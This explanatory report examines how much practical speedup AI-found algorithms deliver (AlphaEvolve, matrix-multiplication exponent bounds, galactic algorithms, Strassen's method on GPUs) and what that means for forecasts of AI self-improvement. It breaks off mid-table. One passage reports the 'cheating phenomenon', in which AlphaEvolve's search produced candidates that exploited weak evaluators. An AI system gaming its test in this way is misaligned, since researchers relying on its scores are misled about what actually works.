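# The practical value of algorithms found by AI, and what it implies for forecasts of self-improvement

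## What must happen before a new algorithm saves time or money?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems, such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, some of which take far more computation than others. People have looked for more efficient ones since the beginning of computing, and in recent years they have also used AI systems to search. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best documented of these systems, a Google DeepMind program of the same name that writes and tests thousands of programs.

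A new algorithm can be a real advance and still save little or no time or money. It may need fewer steps on paper but take longer to run on a chip, or it may speed up an operation that is only a small part of the job. Forecasts in which AI improves itself by finding better algorithms therefore depend on how much of the gain carries over into practice.

### Counting steps

The usual first measure of an algorithm is its operation count, the number of arithmetic steps it performs. One example is matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in modern AI. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two n-by-n matrices, the schoolbook method computes each of the n² entries of the answer with n multiplications and n − 1 additions, for a total of n³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. If n doubles, the work grows about eightfold.

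Computer scientists write this growth rate as O(n³), in "big-O" notation, which keeps the power of n and drops any fixed multiplier. They call the power the exponent, and write ω for the lowest exponent that any method of multiplying matrices can approach. The multiplier that the notation drops is the constant factor, and in practice it can decide everything. Suppose an old method takes n³ steps and a new one takes 20 × n^2.5:

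| n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 400 | 64 million | 64 million |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 200 billion |

The two methods take the same number of steps at n = 400, the crossover size. Below that size, the new method is slower despite its better growth rate. At n = 10,000, it needs a fifth as many steps as the other method. If the constant factor were 2,000 instead of 20, the crossover size would be n = 4 million, where a single matrix has 16 trillion entries.

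If a new method's constant factor is c times the old one's and its exponent is lower by d, it overtakes the old method at an input size of n = c^(1/d). When d is small, this crossover size is very sensitive to c. If the exponents differed by 0.1 instead of 0.5, even a constant factor of 20 would put the crossover size at about 10 trillion. An algorithm whose crossover size exceeds any input found in practice is called a galactic algorithm.

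### From steps to seconds

An operation count gives every step equal weight, although some steps take longer than others on a real machine. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture (Schardl, 2023), gives timings for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A Python program took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours. The same method in C took 1,156 seconds, then 178 after the programmer reordered the loops, then 55 with compiler optimization turned on. All four programs perform the same 69 billion multiplications. The last ran 385 times faster than the first, but still reached only 0.3% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed.

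Loop order matters because it changes the order in which the program reads its data. Chips fetch data from memory in blocks, and a program that uses a whole block before moving on waits less often. Engineers describe the limit that this memory traffic sets with the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a computation performs per byte of data moved. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) gives figures for one graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI work. That chip can perform 19.2 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and move 448 billion bytes a second, so the two limits meet at about 43 operations per byte. A computation below that point is limited by data movement (memory-bound), and one above it is limited by arithmetic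 (compute-bound).

Adding two large n × n matrices requires one addition for every 12 bytes moved (two numbers in, one out), which limits the chip to about 0.2% of its peak speed. Multiplying them uses the chip much more efficiently. If each matrix crosses the memory connection only once, the schoolbook method performs about n/6 operations per byte, and is limited by arithmetic rather than memory once n passes roughly 260. Strassen-type methods multiply matrices block by block, with fewer block multiplications but more additions, so they replace work that the chip does efficiently with work that it does inefficiently.

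The balance also depends on the number format. AI programs often use 16-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. On the same chip, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers quadruples the peak arithmetic speed but leaves the memory bandwidth unchanged. The point at which arithmetic and memory transfer take equal time therefore rises fourfold, to about 171 operations per byte. Each number is half the size, so a given computation does only twice as many operations per byte. Some computations that were compute-bound become memory-bound, and reducing their arithmetic no longer saves time.

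An algorithm's work must also be divided to fit the hardware, because a GPU spreads it across many units that run at once. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) gives an example from attention, the step in which a language model relates the parts of its input to one another. On Nvidia's B300, which has 148 parallel units, a program that splits its work into slightly more than 148 shares needs a second round in which most units sit idle. The B300 has faster 4-bit arithmetic than its predecessor but the same amount of a key on-chip memory, and it ran slightly slower on one long-input test (2,945 against 2,998 trillion operations a second).

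Such results do not transfer reliably from one chip to another. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. Manufacturers also improve the parts of a chip at different rates. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) describes how Nvidia first sped up matrix arithmetic much more than the units that compute exponentials, then doubled the speed of those units in the next version. An algorithm that relieves today's bottleneck may therefore no longer address the main one in two years.

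An operation's share of the arithmetic in an AI job can differ greatly from its share of the running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the training of BERT, an early language model, on the GPUs of the time. Matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic in a layer of the model but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% of the time went to simple operations on large amounts of data. BERT is small by present standards, and larger models do more arithmetic per byte. *Compression Trinity* (2026) accordingly treats the main training phase of current models as compute-bound (limited by arithmetic) and text generation as memory-bound (limited by data movement). A method that saves only arithmetic therefore seems more likely to save time in training than in text generation.

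### How an automated search finds algorithms

AlphaEvolve and its successors share a general design, called automated algorithm search in this report. A person supplies a working program, which may be crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, which is an automatic test that runs a candidate program and returns a score. The system then repeatedly changes the marked parts and scores the resulting programs.

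1. It draws an earlier program from a database, together with a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores the program with its score, and better-scoring programs become likelier starting points for the next round.

Typical systems repeat this loop hundreds to thousands of times, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). The database is designed to keep some variety, because a search that only refines the current best candidate tends to get stuck.

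The test that scores candidates must use little computing time because the loop runs it at every round. Testing 5,000 candidates takes about 140 hours of processor time if each test takes 100 seconds, and half a million hours if each takes 100 hours. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, and they reduce the total by giving each candidate small, easy tests first and dropping those that fail. But nobody can train a leading model at full scale for each of several thousand candidates, so a search for better training methods has to rely on smaller training runs.

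The score also has to be reliable, because the search optimizes for whatever the evaluator rewards. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere might check only a grid of points, and so accept a function that dips below zero between them. Some newer systems add a second AI agent that reviews candidates and rejects those that exploit the test.

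Even an accurate evaluator scores an algorithm only on what it measures. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply small matrices, its evaluator counted multiplications, so an algorithm that scored well might not run faster. When AlphaEvolve worked on code for training Google's Gemini models, the evaluator timed that code on Google's own chips.

### Four stages of a discovery

It helps to sort claims about new algorithms by how far the discovery has come:

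1. A better count or bound. A method needs fewer operations, or a proof establishes a lower growth rate. AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers belongs here: it uses 48 multiplications, against 49 for the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.
2. A faster operation on a real machine. The measure is the speedup, the old running time divided by the new for the same operation on the same machine.
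3. An end-to-end gain in a deployed system. A whole job in regular use, such as a training run, takes less time or costs less.
4. Faster AI research. The next improvement in AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.

Each stage can lose most of the gain from the one before. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2% of them, and a few extra additions and some memory traffic can easily cancel that saving. Some discoveries start at a later stage. Ivanov and colleagues reorganized how data moved through the chip when running BERT, without changing the model's mathematics. One layer ran 1.30 times as fast as in standard software, and the whole model ran 1.19 times as fast. A better kernel, which is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, often brings this kind of gain without changing the operation count.

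A deployed algorithm saves money only if its savings exceed the cost of finding, checking, installing and maintaining it. If that cost is $50,000 and the algorithm makes a job 1% cheaper, the owner breaks even only after $5 million of spending on that job. A large AI company can easily reach that level of spending, but most other users would find it hard to.

### Amdahl's law

The loss between a faster operation and a faster job follows a simple rule, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. Suppose a job takes time T, and one operation accounts for a fraction p of that time. A new algorithm gives the operation a speedup of s. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T, while the operation now takes pT/s. Dividing the new total by the old gives

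new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s

and the speedup of the whole job is the inverse, 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If an operation that takes up 30% of a job's time becomes 1.25 times faster, the job takes 0.70 + 0.30/1.25 = 0.94 of its former time, a reduction of 6%. Even an infinitely fast version could cut the time only to 70%, a speedup of 1.43. Novikov and colleagues report that a 23% faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. By the same arithmetic, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

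The fraction p has to be a share of time, not of operations. Matrix products were 99.8% of the arithmetic in Ivanov and colleagues' measurements, but based on their share of the time, making them instant would make the layer only about 2.6 times faster. Using their share of the arithmetic as p would wrongly give 500 times.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. Chips often overlap arithmetic with data movement, and then the slower of the two determines the total time. If arithmetic takes 8 milliseconds and the simultaneous data movement takes 10, cutting the arithmetic to 6 saves no time.

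Research also speeds up by less than the job does. Suppose the job in the invented case is a training run, and a research project spends half its calendar time waiting for such runs. The 6% saving then shortens the project by 3%. A laboratory may prefer to use the saving to run more or larger experiments, in which case the benefit depends on how much it learns from them.

### Why forecasters care about the stage

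In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a 1966 prediction that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic expects something similar soon, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes his view that AI systems could become able to "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors".

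Forecasters want to know whether such a loop would accelerate progress. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, says it studies the subject because its risk assessments depend on whether the rapid growth in AI capabilities over the past five years will speed up.

Gains from a new algorithm contribute to AI self-improvement only if they reach AI research. A lower operation count that nobody uses doesn't make the next model cheaper to develop. It can still be evidence that AI is becoming a capable inventor, and a forecaster may reasonably give that some weight, but it isn't evidence of savings. A cheaper training run does contribute, by an amount that depends on the size of the saving and how long each round of improvement takes. A forecast of compounding growth needs both quantities, and neither can be read from an operation count. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called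 AlphaEvolve's gains of this type "moderate" and put the feedback time at months.

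## Why do the algorithms with the best growth rates so often go unused?

Computer scientists can work out an algorithm's growth rate on paper, but that rate may be a poor guide to how the algorithm performs on the inputs people actually have. Lipton (2010) introduced the term "galactic algorithm" in *Galactic Algorithms* and credited the name to Ken Regan. Some of these algorithms would take too long on any computer. Others would finish, but a simpler method beats them on realistic data.

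### Three algorithms that nobody runs

One of Lipton's examples comes from a theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Deleting points or lines from a graph, or merging neighboring points, produces smaller graphs called its minors. Some properties carry over from a graph to all its minors. For example, if you can draw a graph without any lines crossing, you can draw its minors that way too. Robertson and Seymour proved that every such property has a test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. But the constant factors multiplying that power are huge. The computer scientist David Johnson joked that, for any graph that fits into the known universe, a running time of the number of points to the 70th power would be preferable to one of Robertson and Seymour's constants.

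Much smaller constants can have the same effect when the improvement in growth rate is slight. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. Its depth is the number of rounds it needs if all comparisons within a round happen at once. Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi proved that a depth proportional to log n is enough to sort n items, a result Lipton also lists as galactic. An older design by Kenneth Batcher needs about (log₂ n)²/2 rounds. If the newer design needed 100 × log₂ n rounds, it would need fewer than Batcher's only when log₂ n exceeded 200, which means lists of more than 10^60 items.

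AI systems produced a more extreme case. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Many theorists assumed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis.

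Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large an input must be before Anthropic's algorithm is faster than the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, this crossover size was about 2^33,858 clauses. Working with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin found improvements that reduced it to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's algorithm has even larger crossover sizes, and both companies state in their papers that these algorithms are not meant to be run.

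The crossover sizes are large because the saving grows extremely slowly. For m clauses, Anthropic's bound on the running time has the form 2^(C × m/√(log m)), where C is a constant. Suppose C is 20 and the older method takes 2^m steps. The new bound is lower only once √(log₂ m) exceeds 20, so m must exceed 2^400. Halving C would lower this threshold to 2^100, which is still far too many clauses for any computer to process.

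The growth rates of algorithms like these are also guaranteed for the hardest possible input, but practical inputs are usually easier. A commenter on Lipton's post pointed out that most of the numbers in a large system of linear equations are often zero, and that software that exploits this saves more than a Strassen-type method would.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication, from 3 to 2.37

Matrix multiplication has one of the longest histories of improvements in growth rate. In 1969, Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply the method, and compute each of the seven smaller products the same way. Doubling the matrix width n multiplies the work by about seven, so the work grows roughly as n raised to the power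 log₂ 7, or about 2.81. A formula that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log v, if it also works on blocks.

Searching for better formulas at small sizes has brought only slight improvements. AlphaEvolve's formula for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, which gives an exponent of 2.79, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's algorithm. For 3-by-3 matrices, *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that any formula that works on blocks and has integer constants needs at least 22 multiplications. Even 22 would give an exponent of 2.814, slightly worse than Strassen's.

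Theorists therefore turned to much larger and less direct constructions, and the upper bound on ω fell as follows:

| Year | ω is at most | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| before 1969 | 3 | schoolbook method |
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 1979 | 2.78 | Bini and colleagues |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2021 | 2.37286 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
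| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues, with AlphaEvolve |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

Dario Bini and colleagues allowed a formula to have an error, as long as the error could be made as small as desired and removed at the end. Arnold Schönhage later computed several separate matrix products together. Strassen then developed the laser method, which produced every record from the late 1980s to August 2026. It combines a very large number of copies of a calculation that is not a matrix product. The theorist then shows that the combination contains many independent matrix products.

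The exponent comes from counting these products as the number of copies goes to infinity, but a program would have to stop at some finite number. At any number a computer could handle, the overheads outweigh the saving, so researchers have analyzed these methods without running them.

The recent records are even further from being programs. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) explains that its bound comes from a numerical optimization problem. Any set of parameters that satisfies the problem's constraints proves an upper bound on ω. The previous record used about 25,000 parameters, and the new one uses about 7 million. These parameters prove that a growth rate is achievable, but they don't give a programmer a procedure for multiplying two particular matrices.

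Their work lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the gain came from applying optimization techniques from machine learning, and the rest came after AlphaEvolve improved the optimization program. If the constant factors were equal, the new exponent would save 0.15% of the operations for n × n matrices with n = 10,000, and n would have to be about 2^6,200 to save half. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound to 2.371159 by the same general route. It notes that the exponent alone doesn't determine how large matrices must be before an algorithm is faster in practice.

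### OpenAI's bound of 9/4

OpenAI's bound was a much larger step and started from a different problem, polynomial multiplication. The company published a bound of 2.258 on September 24, 2026, and lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. The proof uses numerical measures of difficulty to compare multiplication problems. It shows that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but doesn't construct one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

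Other researchers quickly reworked the proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that holds in every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) includes a formula for the bound obtained from polynomials with a given number of coefficients. Two coefficients give an exponent of 2.74 and three give 2.65, so even in theory the simplest versions of the new approach do only a little better than Strassen's algorithm. Beating the laser method's exponent of 2.371 takes about 200 coefficients.

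On October 30, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm. In simplified form, the construction works as follows:

1. Suppose you need to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Multiply A instead by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable of the polynomials. If you shift the results by suitable amounts and add them up, everything cancels except A times the first P and A times the last. The remaining products follow by subtraction. You have obtained c + 1 products with c multiplications.
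2. The sum has a run of zeros between the two products that survive. By adding a tiny multiple of another polynomial to the inputs, you can place part of one more product in this gap. You now have c + 2 results from c multiplications, and each input has become only one coefficient longer.
3. Use polynomials in several variables, and apply the method in each variable. With two variables and c = 4, 16 multiplications give 36 results. Each added variable multiplies the gain again.
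4. So far, all the products share the factor A. Pass removes this restriction by interpolation, which means recovering a polynomial from its values at several points. This costs less than a factor of two.
5. Let the coefficients be matrices, and apply the saving to the rows, the columns and the dimension that the two matrices share. The result is a formula like Strassen's, which multiplies v-by-v block matrices with r smaller products. Applying it repeatedly to the blocks gives the algorithm.

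Each round of the construction makes the polynomials about 1 + 3/(c − 1) times as long and produces 1 + 2/c times as many results per multiplication in each variable. Pass shows that the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The exponent is 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

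Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. The gain from each variable is small, and the construction has fixed losses, such as the extra work of interpolation. The gains outweigh the losses only when there are dozens of variables, and the size of the matrices in the formula grows exponentially with the number of variables. With the parameters used in the proof, the formula doesn't beat the schoolbook method until the matrices have more than 10^100 rows. The proof is designed to reach the exponent, so a version designed for small matrices could probably do much better.

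Some researchers have already looked for smaller constructions. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives explicit approximate formulas for particular sizes, including 2,048. Its reference procedure must evaluate such a formula at 133 different values to obtain one exact product. The paper does not claim a speedup on any processor, and it notes that additions and memory access would affect the speed.

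### How large would the matrices have to be?

Suppose somebody finds a version with a much smaller constant factor, so that it takes c × n^2.25 operations. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³, counting additions. The new method needs fewer operations when

c × n^2.25 < 2n³, or n > (c/2)^(4/3)

For a few invented values of c, this gives:

| Constant factor c | Crossover size n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 184 |
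| 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 85,000 |
| 1 million | 40 million |
| 1 billion | 400 billion |

At n = 40 million, a single matrix has 1.6 quadrillion entries and fills 3.2 petabytes (3.2 million gigabytes) in 16-bit numbers. Matrices in large language models more often have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. To be faster at n = 8,192, the new method would need a constant factor below about 1,700.

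These crossover sizes are optimistic because the schoolbook method uses a chip's arithmetic units very efficiently. If the new method did arithmetic at a tenth of the schoolbook method's rate, its effective constant would be ten times as large, and the crossover size would rise by a factor of about 22.

### What the lower bound leaves open

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. It can't be lower, because the answer alone has n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes "exponent two" as the goal mathematicians were approaching. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent, ω, is exactly 9/4, which makes that goal unreachable.

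Maier outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). If a method with an exponent below 9/4 existed, using it repeatedly would reduce the work needed for a particular kind of computation that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The work would eventually fall below a minimum that OpenAI also proved, so no such method can exist. OpenAI formalized the result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In December, Go Check Yourself reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it had rebuilt the formal proof and confirmed it with two separate checkers.

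This means that neither people nor AI systems will find a general method with an exponent below 9/4. Any further gains in multiplying matrices have to come from lower constant factors, better use of the hardware, or special properties of the matrices.

The theorem puts much weaker limits on what is possible at practical sizes. OpenAI's paper shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upward, no matter how many additions are used. At n = 8,192, this lower bound is about 320 million. The schoolbook method uses 550 billion multiplications, about 1,700 times the bound. Strassen's method, applied all the way down to single numbers, would use 97 billion, about 300 times the bound.

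This gap may overstate how much there is to gain, because OpenAI's lower bound is far too low at small sizes, where mathematicians know more about the true minimum. The bound is three multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices, but the true minimum is seven. For 3-by-3 matrices the bound is six, but formulas with integer constants that work on blocks need at least 22. The bound may be similarly loose at n = 8,192. The theorem would allow a method with ten times fewer multiplications than Strassen's at that size, but it doesn't supply a practical method or give any reason to expect such a large reduction.

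### Does impractical theory pay off later?

A common reply is that theory often looks useless at first and becomes valuable later. Lipton points out that other algorithms may reuse the techniques, computers may change, and later researchers may improve the first version until it is practical. An algorithm can also be valuable without being run if it disproves a conjecture, as algorithms for 3-SAT did.

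Some algorithms come into wide use only after a long delay. In 1960, Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral thesis at MIT. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can correct transmission errors. Decoding them takes many rounds of simple calculations, which was too much for the electronics of the time, and engineers largely forgot about the codes. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered them in the mid-1990s and showed that they come close to the theoretical limit for reliable communication. The satellite television standard DVB-S2 adopted them in 2003, more than 40 years after the thesis, and 5G mobile networks also use them. The biggest change in that time was that chips became faster and cheaper.

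Fully homomorphic encryption took less time to come into use. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, and Craig Gentry published the first complete scheme in 2009. A commenter on Lipton's post suggested it as an example of a galactic algorithm. Jonathan Katz, a cryptographer, objected that an implementation already existed, although it was not yet efficient. Over the following decade, cryptographers replaced Gentry's scheme with ones that needed much less computation. In 2024, Apple included one in its iPhone software, where it lets the phone look up information about a caller without revealing the number to the server. The delay was about 15 years, and most of the improvement came from new algorithms.

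Strassen's method is a less clear case. Lipton included it among the galactic algorithms in 2010, 41 years after its publication, and said that nobody had used it in actual computation for many years. Michael Mitzenmacher, a computer scientist, disagreed in the comments, saying that his students regularly found it faster than simple schoolbook code for matrices with a few hundred rows, as long as they switched to the schoolbook method for small blocks. Others replied that expert-tuned schoolbook code is far faster than what the students wrote. One calculated that if such code has a tenfold advantage, Strassen's method catches up only at 155,201 rows. Larger matrices and better implementations have since made the method more competitive, and measurements on current chips show that it helps in some cases.

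We can't infer from these examples how often impractical theory becomes useful, because people remember the successes. Several results on Lipton's list remain unused, including the sorting network of Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi and the Coppersmith–Winograd method of matrix multiplication, both more than 35 years old.

Gallager's codes and Gentry's encryption became useful once they could be run fast enough, because they did something that the alternatives did less well or could not do at all. A galactic method for multiplying matrices, however, gives the same answer as existing methods, so it is useful only if it is faster. Faster chips speed up both kinds of method and don't change the crossover size, so they help only if people also start to multiply much larger matrices. Going from n = 8,192 to n = 40 million would take about 100 billion times as much computation per product with the schoolbook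 method. Better hardware alone is therefore unlikely to make such an algorithm useful, and it would need a much smaller constant factor.

AI could shorten this delay. The delays of 15 to 40 years come from a time when people did nearly all the work. Pass published an explicit algorithm four weeks after OpenAI's proof, with extensive help from OpenAI's coding assistant. Majdoddin's improvements to the 3-SAT algorithm appeared in the same month as the original. However, neither came close to a practical program. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, can't beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever their constant factors. A usable algorithm would therefore need a different construction, which nobody has found.

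## How much time do Strassen-type methods save on real hardware?

Nobody has a usable program for the methods behind the exponent of 9/4, but Strassen's method takes only eleven lines to write down, and programmers have timed it on many chips. In recent tests, the best implementations computed large matrix products about 8–18% faster on average. A version safe enough for a language-model service raised the service's throughput by 1–6%. The gains depend heavily on the chip, and the same code ran slower than the ordinary method on Nvidia's H100.

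### The seven products

Two large matrices, A and B, can each be divided into four blocks, numbered by row and column so that A₁₂ is the top right block of A. The schoolbook method computes each block of the product C by adding two block products, such as C₁₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, so it needs eight block multiplications and four block additions in total.

Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out Strassen's alternative, which begins with seven products:

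- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four blocks of C:

- C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

When you expand M₃ + M₅, the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel, leaving A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, the top-right block of the product. The other blocks work the same way, with more terms to cancel. Soon after Strassen's discovery, Shmuel Winograd proved that seven multiplications is the minimum, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* recounts.

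One level of Strassen's method uses 7 block multiplications instead of 8, or 12.5% fewer. Two levels use 49 instead of 64, or 23.4% fewer. A program could keep dividing the matrices down to single numbers, but *Fast and Practical Strassen's Matrix Multiplication using FPGAs* (2024) notes that practical implementations stop after a few levels.

Strassen's method needs 18 block additions per level instead of 4. For n = 8,192, one level saves about 137 billion operations and adds 235 million, less than 0.2% as many. If every operation took the same time, one level would save time from n = 16 upward.

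### What uses up the saving

The additions take longer than their number suggests, because they are memory-bound and can't use the special units that AI chips have for matrix products.

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, give a formula for this cost. We can apply it to Nvidia's H20, a chip that the company designed for China under US export controls. The H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 but less than a sixth of its speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. For n = 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, the formula gives roughly the following:

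- The ordinary method takes 7.4 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 148 trillion operations a second.
- One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of that, or 0.93 milliseconds.
- The program must read A and B, write seven sums of blocks for each, and write C. This moves 0.87 billion bytes, which takes 0.22 milliseconds at 4 trillion bytes a second.

The net saving is 0.71 milliseconds, or 9.6% instead of 12.5%. More generally, one level saves time on square matrices only if

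n > 26 × (arithmetic operations per second) / (numbers moved per second)

This threshold is about 1,900 for the H20 and about 15,000 for the H100, using Nvidia's published peak speeds for the latter. Both figures are rough because the formula assumes the chip always runs at full speed and never adds and multiplies at the same time. Still, they show that Strassen's method suits chips whose arithmetic is slow relative to their memory.

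The intermediate results also take up memory. The seven sums of quarter-size blocks are together 1.75 times as large as the original matrix, and the 49 sums for two levels are about three times as large. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) warns that a simple implementation can overflow the chip's fast memory or run out of memory altogether.

The shape of the matrices can reduce the savings further. In a language model, one side of the matrix is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) being processed, which changes from one request to the next. With only a few tokens, the product is memory-bound and Strassen's method can't help. Large matrices may also divide unevenly among a chip's parallel units. Zhu and colleagues give the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on the H20, which has 78 such units. If each unit handles all seven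 products for its part of the result, the job takes 28 rounds, compared with 23 if the same work were spread evenly. That is about 22% longer, which is more than one level of the method can save.

Better programming can recover some of these losses. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) merged the additions into the multiplication program, so fewer intermediate results went through memory. This lowered the crossover size from at least 7,168 to 1,536 for 32-bit numbers. Different hardware could recover more. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) describes a circuit that performs the extra additions and data movement at the same time as the multiplications, but the chips that AI companies already own were built for the ordinary method.

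Rounding is a separate problem because it affects the answer as well as the speed. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1 and B₂₂ = 10,000. The schoolbook method gives C₁₂ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10,000 = 1. Strassen's method first needs B₁₂ − B₂₂ = −9,999, which the computer rounds to −10,000. M₃ is then −10,000 and M₅ is 10,000, so C₁₂ comes out as 0 because the rounding discarded the 1. Such errors are rare and slight with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, but the 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) that many AI services use keep little more than one digit.

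### AlphaTensor

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind AI system that searches for better formulas of Strassen's kind by playing a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix product. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication. Any sequence of moves that reaches all zeros gives a correct formula, and the player tries to get there in as few moves as possible.

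AlphaTensor's best-known result was a formula for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two levels of Strassen's method. It works only in binary arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The formula relies on terms cancelling that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic, so AI programs can't use it. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different formulas for 4-by-4 matrices, but none with fewer than 49 multiplications. It did better on some other sizes, such as a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix, where it reduced the best known number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

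In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for formulas that ran quickly on a particular chip, either Nvidia's V100 or Google's TPU v2. They used 8,192 by 8,192 matrices. Each formula split each matrix into 16 blocks of 2,048 by 2,048, and the program multiplied these blocks in the ordinary way. The table gives speeds relative to standard matrix multiplication on the same chip, which on the V100 meant Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

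| Chip and number format | n | Two levels of Strassen | AlphaTensor's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
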